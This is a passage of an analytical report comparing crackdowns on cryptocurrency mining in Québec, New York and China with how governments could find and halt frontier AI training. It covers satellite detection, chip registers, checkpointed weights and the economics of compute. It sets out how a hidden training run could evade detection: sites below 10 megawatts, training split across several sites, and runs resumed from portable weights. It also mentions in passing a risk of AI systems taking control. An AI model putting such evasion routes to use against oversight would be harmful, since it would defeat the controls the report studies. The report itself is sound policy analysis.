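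In April 2019 the Régie replaced the freeze with a quota. Hydro-Québec's *The Régie de l'énergie hands down its decision in the blockchain file* (2019) lists 158 megawatts for Hydro-Québec's existing mining customers, 210 for those of municipal utilities and 300 for newcomers, a total of 668. Newcomers had to compete for their share. According to Hydro-Québec's *Selection process*, 90% of a bid's score depended on jobs, payroll and investment in Québec, each measured per megawatt, and the other 10% on reuse of waste heat. Most mines create few jobs for the power they use, so these criteria favored the unusual mines that created more.

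The 2019 decision also gave Hydro-Québec a limited right to turn off running machines. Miners must cut their consumption at peak times when the utility asks, for up to 300 hours a year, or 3.4% of the time. They know about this when they sign up and can plan for it, whereas Kazakhstan's registered miners lost their power despite a minister's promise.

Other governments with plentiful hydropower have taken similar steps. Manitoba suspended new mining connections in November 2022, and Norway's government said in 2025 that it planned to temporarily ban new mining data centres.

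### New York's law of 2022

New York's restrictions began in Plattsburgh, a small city in the north of the state, which imposed an 18-month moratorium on new mines in 2018. In November 2022 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a statewide law that is much narrower than the ban on mining that news reports and lawyers often described. The law firm Baker McKenzie, for example, called New York the first state to impose "such a ban".

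The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2021) covered only fossil-fuel power plants that supplied a cryptocurrency mine directly, so mines that bought power from the public grid could open or expand as before. For two years, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation could not issue new air permits for such plants. It could still renew existing permits unless the renewal would increase the electricity used for mining. The law applied only to applications filed after it was signed.

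The Chamber of Digital Commerce, an industry group, objected that New York had never sidelined another industry like this for its energy use, and predicted that miners would move to friendlier states. A company that New York turned away could try Texas, so the law could limit local pollution without reducing mining nationwide.

The law also required a study of mining's environmental effects, including the location and electricity use of every mine in the state. The department had one year to finish it, including 120 days of public comment and hearings in eight regions. Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) reported that the study was almost a year overdue and the moratorium would end on 22 November 2024. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, was campaigning against mining, but Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) supports its account,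 reporting that the department published only a draft, in 2025. Legislators had meant to use the pause to decide what to do about mining, but it ended before they had the evidence. An Assembly bill to extend the moratorium had one sponsor and no Senate counterpart, according to the New York State Assembly's *A05353 Summary*.

### Greenidge: trying to close a running mine

The best test of whether New York could close an existing mine involved a different law. Greenidge Generation mines bitcoin beside Seneca Lake, in a former coal plant that it converted to natural gas in 2017. Officials could refuse to renew the plant's air permit, but they could not stop the mine by ordering a grid company to cut its power, because the plant generates that power on site.

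New York's Department of Environmental Conservation denied Greenidge Generation's air permits in June 2022, after months of local protest, according to WSKG's *Environmental regulator denies Greenidge Generation’s air permits over cryptocurrency mining* (2022). It relied on the state's 2019 climate law, which requires agencies to consider whether a decision would interfere with the state's emission limits. If it would, they must consider whether the decision is still justified and what could reduce the harm.

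Earthjustice's *Cryptominer Greenidge Tries to Gift Finger Lakes Community* explains that state law let the plant keep running while its administrative hearing was pending. That process took almost two years. In September 2023, a department judge ruled that the climate law allowed the department to refuse the permit, and the department confirmed its refusal on 8 May 2024. Greenidge sued in August. The department then agreed to let the plant run until mid-November, according to *Greenidge extends operations stay amid permit dispute* (2024).

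On 14 November 2024 a state court annulled the refusal but agreed with the department on two important points. According to the case summary in Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*, the court found that the department could refuse a permit under the climate law and had reasonably concluded that the plant conflicted with the state's emission limits. However, the department had not considered whether the plant was justified despite that conflict, so the court sent the case back for it to do so. News reports such as *New York judge rejects state efforts to shutter bitcoin mine* (Offenhartz, 2024) presented this mixed ruling as a defeat for the state.

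The state could have tried again, but it settled in November 2025, 40 months after the first refusal. Rochester Beacon's *DEC signs agreement with Greenidge, ends legal battle* (2025) reports that Greenidge must cut its permitted greenhouse-gas emissions by 44% and its actual emissions by 25% by 2030. If both percentages describe the same limit, the plant had been emitting about three-quarters of what its old permit allowed, so the 44% figure overstates the cut in actual emissions. Earthjustice complained in *Governor Hochul Abandons NY Climate Law and Communities in Back-Room Deal* that the mine could now run for at least another five years.

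The table sets the Greenidge case beside British Columbia's pause and Sichuan's power cutoff.

| | British Columbia, 2022 | Greenidge, 2022–25 | Sichuan, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Mines not yet connected | One running mine | 26 running sites |
| Legal basis | Cabinet order under the utilities law | Refusal of an air permit under the climate law | Notice from two provincial agencies |
| Notice to miners | None before the order, a letter 33 days after it | A permit review lasting months | Less than two days |
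| Right to challenge | Court case, which the company lost | Hearing and court case, which the company partly won | None in the notice |
| Time to take effect | 7 days | Never took effect | 2 days |

Courts in both democracies were slow. The delay hurt Conifex, which had to wait without power while it argued its case, but in Greenidge's case it hurt the state, because the company could keep mining. A government that wants to close a running site in a country with strong courts therefore needs either a law that takes effect before appeals are finished or the patience to win a long case.

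New York had not passed a law ordering existing mines to close. It relied on an environmental permit process that was never designed for emergencies, and it lost the case because of its own department's error. Its failure therefore does not prove that a democracy cannot close existing mines. Still, officials in New York, Québec and British Columbia had years to seek a law that would do so, and they chose to limit growth instead.

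### The same tools applied to AI

Several miners facing these restrictions have turned to AI. Conifex told BC Hydro in May 2024 that it would use its two sites for AI instead of mining, and argued that its applications could go ahead unchanged. The appeal court left that question to the Utilities Commission. The buildings, location and 300 megawatts would be the same, so a ban that applies only to mining does little to limit demand on the grid if applicants can name another use. British Columbia has since also limited the power available to new AI projects.

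New York has moved in the same direction. In 2026 Plattsburgh considered a proposal covering both mines and data centres. On 4 June the state legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more. The votes were 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

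Hochul did not sign the bill. On 14 July she issued an executive order with a higher threshold of 50 megawatts. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) summarises how it works:

- The Department of Environmental Conservation must put on hold every application for a discretionary permit to build or expand a large data centre, including pending ones, unless it had already declared the application complete.
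- Sites used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care are exempt.
- Routine approvals that leave officials no discretion can continue, and so can permits from local governments.
- The pause lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, completes an environmental impact study.

According to the order, data centres had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to New York's grid. That is more than two and a half times what China's Bitcoin mines used before the 2021 ban, although some of these projects would fall below the order's 50-megawatt threshold and others would never have been built. Like the mining law, the order does not affect computers that are already running. It also gives developers a reason to build smaller, and Davis Polk advises clients to consider redesigning projects to stay below the threshold. Splitting one site into several buildings would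 not work, because the order counts neighboring facilities together.

New York's data center order has no fixed deadline, as Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out, although Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) described the pause as lasting up to a year, and Hochul expects roughly the same. The mining study took about 33 months just to reach a draft. If the new study took as long, the pause would continue into 2029. A delay would therefore extend this pause, whereas the mining moratorium lapsed before its late study gave the state the evidence.

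The legislature's stricter bill had not yet reached Hochul in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

Greenidge may also become a test of these rules. The company, now called Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, has asked for another 200 megawatts from the grid to turn the mine into a data centre, according to Misdary (2026), in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*. Its emissions settlement would hardly restrict this, because grid electricity does not add to the plant's own emissions. The request is four times the executive order's threshold, but the Department of Environmental Conservation would not say whether the pause applied. It had not yet received an application for the change of use.

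By November the company was exploring a first AI facility of 14 megawatts, according to *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026). That facility alone would be too small to fall under either the order or the legislature's bill. But the existing mine has more than 20,000 machines, which would draw about 70 megawatts at 3.5 kilowatts each. If officials counted the whole site as one data centre, it would exceed both thresholds.

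### Local votes in November 2026

Many restrictions on data centres come from local governments, as Plattsburgh's restriction on mining did. The Energy Mag reports that commissioners in Thomas County, Georgia, temporarily halted new AI data centres while officials studied their effects. It also cites an industry estimate that local opposition has delayed or blocked $64 billion of data-centre projects in the United States. That figure is a poor measure of how much computing capacity the country has lost, since delayed projects may still open and blocked ones may move to another town.

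On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-center construction, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only one town voted in favor of data centers, according to a Bloomberg headline on the same page. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI among voters' concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. People living near cryptocurrency mines had made mostly the same complaints, which concern a data center's effects on its neighbors rather than what its computers calculate. A developer who pays for grid upgrades and builds a quieter site could satisfy many of these voters without doing any less computing.

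State elections held the same day could matter more than the local measures. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. A developer that loses a local vote can look for another town, but a statewide moratorium would close off Texas, which has attracted roughly half of US Bitcoin mining.

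## What makes AI data centres easier to find and switch off than mines

The largest AI data centres use more power than the largest cryptocurrency mines, belong to fewer owners and take much longer to replace. A government that ordered them to stop would therefore find most of the big sites more easily than China found its mines in 2021. Small sites are much harder to find, because a building with 1,000 AI chips looks much like a supermarket from above.

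### Size and ownership

*AI data centers*, a database run by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, covers 99 sites. Together, their computers can draw 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other equipment. The largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts. The next largest are an Amazon site at New Carlisle that Anthropic uses (1,037 megawatts) and an Oracle site at Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses (824 megawatts). The computers at the five largest sites can draw 4.4 gigawatts, about as much as all of China's Bitcoin mines drew before the ban.

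These figures are outsiders' estimates, and they change fast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November. Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. It estimates that about 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Companies are planning much larger sites, including a 10-gigawatt campus described in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

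Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The AI sites average 159 megawatts, but Epoch looks for large sites, so the typical AI site is smaller.

AI computing power is concentrated in fewer companies than Bitcoin mining is. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In the Cambridge mining survey, 49 firms together accounted for nearly half of Bitcoin's hashrate. AI computing is also concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China.

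| Feature | Bitcoin mines | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sites | Up to 500 MW in the US count | 1,246 MW |
| Smallest useful site | One machine, 3.5 kW | Thousands of chips for a frontier training run |
| Owners | 49 firms with nearly half of hashrate | 5 companies with 71% of computing power |
| Largest national share | China, 44% before its ban | United States, about 72% |
| Time to replace a closed site | Weeks to about a year | About one to four years |
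| New hardware | Few makers, sales to China continued after the ban | Few makers, exports partly controlled |

Companies often train models in data centres that someone else owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and the contracts for particular sites are often secret. A government could close a whole site without knowing its tenants, but it would need the owner's records to stop only one tenant's training.

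### How researchers find the sites

AI computing power is usually counted in H100s, an Nvidia chip. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That outdated figure comes from November 2025, when the database described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had only 13 large American sites. By 3 December 2026, the database covered 46% of global AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

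The other 54% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and works mostly from public sources. A government could also demand power contracts, tax records and customer lists.

Epoch's researchers search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After news reports placed new Amazon data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county, saw a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Once they find a site, they check its size against building and air-quality permits. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

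The method also works in China, where outsiders have less access to permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, once a major cryptocurrency mining region, has 170 megawatts of computers, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

Some large sites are harder to recognise. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and produce more heat.

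### Buildings stay, workloads move

George and colleagues compare how easily the two industries can escape a national restriction. Miners often work from containers that they can load onto a truck. AI companies invest more in fixed equipment, such as advanced cooling and fibre-optic connections, so their buildings are less mobile in the short term. Their computing work is easier to move than the buildings, because a company can send a job over the internet to a data centre in another country. The study bases this comparison on reasoning, while its estimates for mining are based on measurement.

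Unlike mining machines, chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so they need dense high-speed cabling. A large site also needs its own substation, and developers must order the transformers long in advance. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large AI sites take just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. By contrast, Bitcoin's global hashrate had roughly recovered about six months after China's ban.

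Epoch estimates that a site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computers, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. An owner who removed every chip from Colossus 2 would therefore leave behind about $15 billion of construction. The owner could in principle move the chips and networking equipment, which are worth about twice as much. Builders can save time by using weatherproof tents, as Meta does for part of its Prometheus site, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, but the tents still need power and cooling.

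How much AI training could move abroad depends on which country halts it. If a country with few data centres did so, companies could probably move nearly all of the work. Moving it out of the United States would be harder, because the rest of the world has received only about 28% of the computing power sold since 2022, and other customers are probably already using most of that.

### Few chip suppliers

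Governments can limit AI computing by restricting the supply of new chips, without having to find any data centres. Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten describe even fewer companies further up the supply chain: Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

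Because so few companies supply AI chips, officials could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its destination. They could also compare the number of chips sold with the number found at known sites to see how many were missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends focusing on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

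A register would cover much of the industry quickly, because sales are growing so fast. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth is steady, the share of all computing power sold in the latest year is

1 − 1/2.5 = 60%

A register started a year before a halt would cover about 60% of the total, and one started two years before would cover 84%. If governments also halted chip production, the register would stop growing, and they would have to find the older, unregistered chips some other way.

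Mining hardware also comes from only a few manufacturers, but China did not use this to enforce its ban, and Canaan kept selling machines to Chinese customers. Stopping such sales would have gradually reduced covert mining within a few years, even if inspectors had found no mines. The decline would have been slower where free power kept old machines profitable.

Supplier control also has gaps. Epoch AI's estimates for China leave out smuggled chips, and Huawei's supply chain is partly separate from Nvidia's. But Huawei is a much smaller producer. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

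### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: controlling known sites, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding hidden sites. They ask what happens to each task as better methods reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, so that ever smaller sites could be used to break the rules.

Known sites should remain controllable, since inspectors can monitor each chip or, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole building. Chip tracking should also keep working, because all new chips come from the same few factories. Detection fails first, because smaller sites look like a larger number of ordinary buildings.

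Satellite detection of data centres becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite researcher Joshua Clymer's classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They warn that the limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Larger sites are easier to recognise because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. Smaller sites can use the same air-conditioning equipment as neighbouring buildings.

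The table also shows how long a site of each size would take to reach two proposed limits on the total number of calculations in a training run. These times would apply if each H100 ran at half its peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| H100s at the site | What it resembles | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A large data centre or heavy industry | 3 hours | 4 months |
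| 10,000 | A data centre, mine or factory | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | A hospital, hotel or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | An ordinary commercial building | 4 months | 320 years |

A site too small for satellites to recognise would need more than three years for one run prohibited under the 10²⁷ limit. Under the 10²⁴ limit, a site that resembles a supermarket could finish a prohibited run in 12 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lower limit and would also ban keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as six mining machines, so finding them would depend on sales records, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

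More efficient chips make hidden data centres harder to find. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 10 megawatts of computers are equivalent to about 11,800 H100s, compared with only 4,800 at the Huawei site's efficiency. A hidden site with Huawei's current chips would therefore need about two and a half times as much power as one with Colossus 2's efficiency to do the same work, which would make it easier to spot.

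Anyone hiding a large site also has to obtain the chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The owners of a million H100s would have to spread them over at least 100 sites to keep each one below the satellite limit.

### Mining as a test

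The mining crackdowns broadly support the argument that large sites are easier to find and switch off than small ones. Large, known mines in Sichuan and Kazakhstan lost power within days of an order. Many small mines in China escaped, and police in Malaysia still have to raid small mines one building at a time.

Some very large mines also survived, including some in Fuzhou and Kazakhstan that officials or powerful owners had protected. Poor detection does not explain their survival. Legal and commercial obstacles often stopped enforcement against mines before any technical limit did. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these obstacles out of their analysis but acknowledge that they could have the same effect.

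Small AI sites are also less useful to their owners than small mines. A mining machine earns the same in a farmhouse as in a warehouse, so miners lose little by spreading their machines across many sites. Powering 100,000 H100s would take about 1,500 sites the size of a typical Malaysian mine, and the chips would still have to work together. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of training across several data centres are making it easier to split up AI work. They think monitors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips, which is below the limit for satellite detection.

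### What electricity can and cannot reveal

A power company can easily detect a constant load of 10 megawatts, but it cannot tell from the load alone that the customer is training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, and mines, smelters and paper mills can have similar loads. A 100-kilowatt site is one of millions of similar commercial customers in the United States alone. Electricity data are most useful when combined with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may use far too much power for its supposed purpose.

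A government can order its own utilities to search their records for data centres, but it can't order foreign utilities to do so, and a state hiding a data centre could tell its utility to keep quiet. Satellites can be used to look for data centres abroad without that state's cooperation. Internet traffic is less useful for finding data centres than it was for finding mines, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

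Utilities have no data on sites that generate all their own power, whether they are mines or AI data centres. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 would generate all their own power. Colossus 2 has used gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Such plants are still hard to hide from domestic authorities because turbines need air permits. To shut a site down, officials could cut off its gas instead of its electricity.

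Backup generators are another obstacle to a cutoff like Sichuan's. A mine stops when the grid company disconnects it, but many data centres have enough diesel generators to keep running at full power. Epoch notes that the largest new sites increasingly have much less backup. At sites with full backup, officials would have to order the operator to shut down, or go in and switch off the generators themselves.

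## Why stopping frontier AI training would be harder than stopping mining

A government could find and switch off most large AI data centres faster than China closed its mines, but a halt to frontier AI training could still fail if one developer finished one run in secret. China's mining ban relieved power grids even though many miners carried on. AI chips also earn far more than mining machines and do work that other people rely on, and governments want the results for themselves.

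How much these differences matter depends on what the government is trying to stop.

| Task | What has to stop | For how long | Closest mining precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting one run | One computation, at one site or a few linked sites | Days to months | Sichuan's cutoff of 26 listed sites |
| Closing one company's sites | All computing at sites the company owns or rents | Until it complies or a court intervenes | New York's case against Greenidge |
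| Banning an activity for years | Every training run above a limit, whoever operates it | Years | China's ban since 2021 |

### How much a ban can miss

In October 2025, miners in China still had about 14% of the world's hashrate. The Chinese government could tolerate this because the strain on its grids falls roughly in proportion to the amount of mining. Training is different because it produces a file that anyone who has it can copy. A single completed run could produce the model that a ban was meant to prevent.

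China's surviving mines show how much computing a ban can miss. Their 145 EH/s is 145 million terahashes (trillion guesses) per second. At 20 joules per terahash, about the average efficiency of late 2025, they would have drawn

145 million × 20 joules per second = 2.9 GW

An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the site's other equipment, so the same electricity could run 2.2 million of them. At half their peak speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 hours. Most of the models that the AI developer Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026).

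A secret developer could also train more slowly. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over 90 days would take about 12,900 H100s drawing 17 megawatts, 0.6% of the power China's miners were using.

But this calculation covers only electricity. The developer would also have to buy AI chips, because a Bitcoin ASIC cannot train a model. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 12,900 would cost about $400 million and 2.2 million would cost about $70 billion. The chips would also need fast links between them, so the developer could not scatter them among farmhouses as a miner can.

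Thousands of tiny sites are less of a worry because training needs fast links. A dozen sites with 1,000 chips each are more concerning, because developers are getting better at training across several data centres. Getting enough chips may not be an obstacle either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier chips to a company, and that 1.12 million of these were in China. Many of the rest probably belong to small, lawful businesses, but a secret training run would need only 0.3% of the untraced total.

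Computing capacity that officials fail to find matters most when a ban is meant to last for years. If they want to halt a single training run and know where it is, hidden chips elsewhere matter only if the developer can move the run to them.

### What survives a power cut

A mine that reopens after a month can carry on as before, although other miners have collected the coins it would have earned, because mining doesn't build on earlier work. Training does, and equipment often fails during a long run, so developers regularly save the model's weights and the other data needed to continue. After a power cut, they lose only the work done since the last save.

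Saved training progress is also easy to move, whereas Chinese miners took months to move their machines abroad. Scher and colleagues describe current models as having hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The files needed to resume training can be several times larger, but a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would carry 16 terabytes in under four hours.

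The later officials stop a training run, the smaller the site that can finish it. For example, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 116 days on 100,000 H100s. If officials cut the power on day 100, a site with only 10,000 H100s could finish the remaining work in about 160 days, whereas the full run would have taken it more than three years.

Stopping training would not remove models that are already finished. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The newest scored 186.3 on the company's own version of a general capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. If a government had stopped all training at the end of November, Anthropic would still have had a model better than any it had released.

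However, saved weights don't improve without more training, and resuming the run takes thousands of chips. Most large groups of chips are at sites that officials could watch, so halting a run for good would require officials to monitor suitable sites after cutting the power. They could also order the company to surrender its copies of the weights, but they could hardly be sure of getting every one.

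A developer who obeys an order to halt loses time, but can resume the training run from its saved progress once the government is satisfied. This makes a short halt easier to accept than it is for a miner, who permanently loses the income they would have earned during it.

### What a megawatt-hour earns

AI chips earn at least 35 times as much from each unit of electricity as mining machines do. Miners quote their revenue in dollars per day for each petahash per second (PH/s), which is a thousand terahashes per second. On 6 December 2026 it was $19.04, a record low, according to Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*. At 20 joules per terahash, one PH/s draws 20 kilowatts and uses 0.48 megawatt-hours a day, so a miner earns

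$19.04 / 0.48 MWh = $40 per MWh

For AI, the market rent of a chip takes the place of mining revenue. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an H100's hourly rent in mid-October, which works out at

$2.74 / 0.0013 MWh = $2,110 per MWh

The table adds two mining machines from Belov's article, the advertised rent of an H100, and the rent of a B200, a newer Nvidia chip. The B200's rent comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the figure for the chip's power draw is a generous assumption.

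| Equipment | Revenue | Power draw | Revenue per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older mining machine (S19K Pro) | $2.28 a day | 2.76 kW | $34 |
| Mining at 20 joules per terahash | $19.04 a day per PH/s | 20 kW per PH/s | $40 |
| Newer mining machine (S21 XP) | $5.14 a day | 3.65 kW | $59 |
| H100, rent in actual transactions | $2.74 an hour | 1.3 kW | $2,110 |
| H100, advertised rent | $3.53 an hour | 1.3 kW | $2,720 |
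| B200 | $9.52 an hour | 2 kW | $4,760 |

*Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) lists Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf among the mining companies that have signed AI data-centre deals worth billions of dollars.

The gap affects how hard owners would fight an order to switch off. The median firm in the Cambridge survey paid $45 per megawatt-hour for power. At December's prices, a firm paying that much would have saved money by switching off a machine that used 20 joules per terahash. An owner renting out H100s who paid the same for power would lose about $2,060 for every megawatt-hour not used. A 100-megawatt site would lose about $5 million a day, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying and litigation. Greenidge, a much smaller business, kept its mine open through more than three years of legal dispute.

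Penalties designed for miners would barely affect an AI company. Guizhou's punitive electricity rate, about $310 per megawatt-hour, is nearly eight times what a miner earns from that much electricity at December's prices, but only 15% of what an H100 earns in rent from the same amount. A 10-megawatt AI site would earn enough in 70 minutes to pay the maximum company fine in Russia's bill, about $25,000.

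An H100 owner would also find it worthwhile to run on backup power. If electricity from diesel generators cost $400 per megawatt-hour, a miner would lose $360 on each megawatt-hour, while the H100 owner would have $1,700 left after paying for the electricity. Officials who cut grid power to a site with full backup might therefore have to stop its fuel deliveries too.

Revenue overstates profit because AI equipment is expensive. Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, spread over five years, comes to about $870 per megawatt-hour. But owners have already spent that money by the time a shutdown order arrives, and those with loans to repay have even more reason to resist.

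A better objection is that the rent reflects all of a chip's uses, not just training. If officials halt one run but leave the site open, the company can use the chips to serve customers or rent them out. Renters should be easy to find. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that H100 rents rose by 22% in a month because newer chips were scarce, although the H100 was four years old. Rents would fall if many companies had to stop training at once, but most would still lose much less than if their sites closed. A government could therefore expect less resistance to an order that covers only training, although companies would lose whatever they expected to earn from the new model.

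### Who else depends on the chips

When Sichuan cut power to its Bitcoin mines, payments slowed for a few weeks, but few people outside the industry had reason to notice. An AI data centre may train a new model while also running models for hospitals, companies and government offices, so cutting its power would stop those services as well as the training.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose changing what the chips do instead of switching them off. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing between uses, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit research aimed at making models more capable. Their illustrative company reduces such research from 64% of its computing to 19% and increases the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

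They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research) by about a year. They do not think this alone would be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use the year to set up stricter, longer-lasting rules.

The example also suggests that closing some of a company's sites need not harm its customers. The company uses 19% of its computing to serve them and another 4% to run software that screens for misuse. Because cloud software can move jobs between sites, the company could lose three-quarters of its computers and still serve everyone, provided the remaining computers could do the work.

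But the company would decide which jobs to move. It could keep its training run going on the remaining computers and drop customers, who would complain to the government. To stop a run by closing sites, officials would have to close every site the company could use, or check what the company was running at the rest.

Checking how chips are being used is harder than cutting off their power. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI models, ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first. Koopmanschap and Barten describe other methods, such as repeating a declared computation to see whether the results match, or building chips that stop working without a current licence. They think these checks are valuable mainly because they would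 make a complete shutdown unnecessary, which would make an agreement easier to accept.

Developers may disclose some of the information without a law requiring it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computing power, and says that outside evaluators will verify Anthropic's figures.

Halting one training run would do little harm to other users if the operator cooperated, since it could stop that job and leave the rest of the site running. Closing all of one company's sites would hurt its customers until they found another supplier. A ban lasting years seems to require some way of separating training from other uses, because voters and businesses are unlikely to give up AI services for that long.

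### Governments with a stake in AI

China's central government disliked cryptocurrency mining and had little to lose by shutting it down, but leading governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength. Even Scher and colleagues, who want to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their plan.

Enforcement suffered where states or powerful officials benefited from mining, as in Iran and the Chinese city of Fuzhou. A government that wants advanced AI might similarly exempt its military or a favored company, and outsiders would find such an exemption much harder to detect than a local official's protection of a mine.

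Foreign competitors would also make stopping training harder. Miners abroad earned more after China's ban, but the ban still relieved China's power grids. A country that halted training because it considered the next models dangerous would gain much less if a rival built them a few months later.

Leading developers are only months ahead of their followers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

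Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Short halts also use up part of a lead. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has postponed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks. If the company had stopped all work for six weeks while its rivals kept their pace, it would have lost 45% of a 93-day lead. But it postponed only one stage of one model's training, so the loss should be much smaller.

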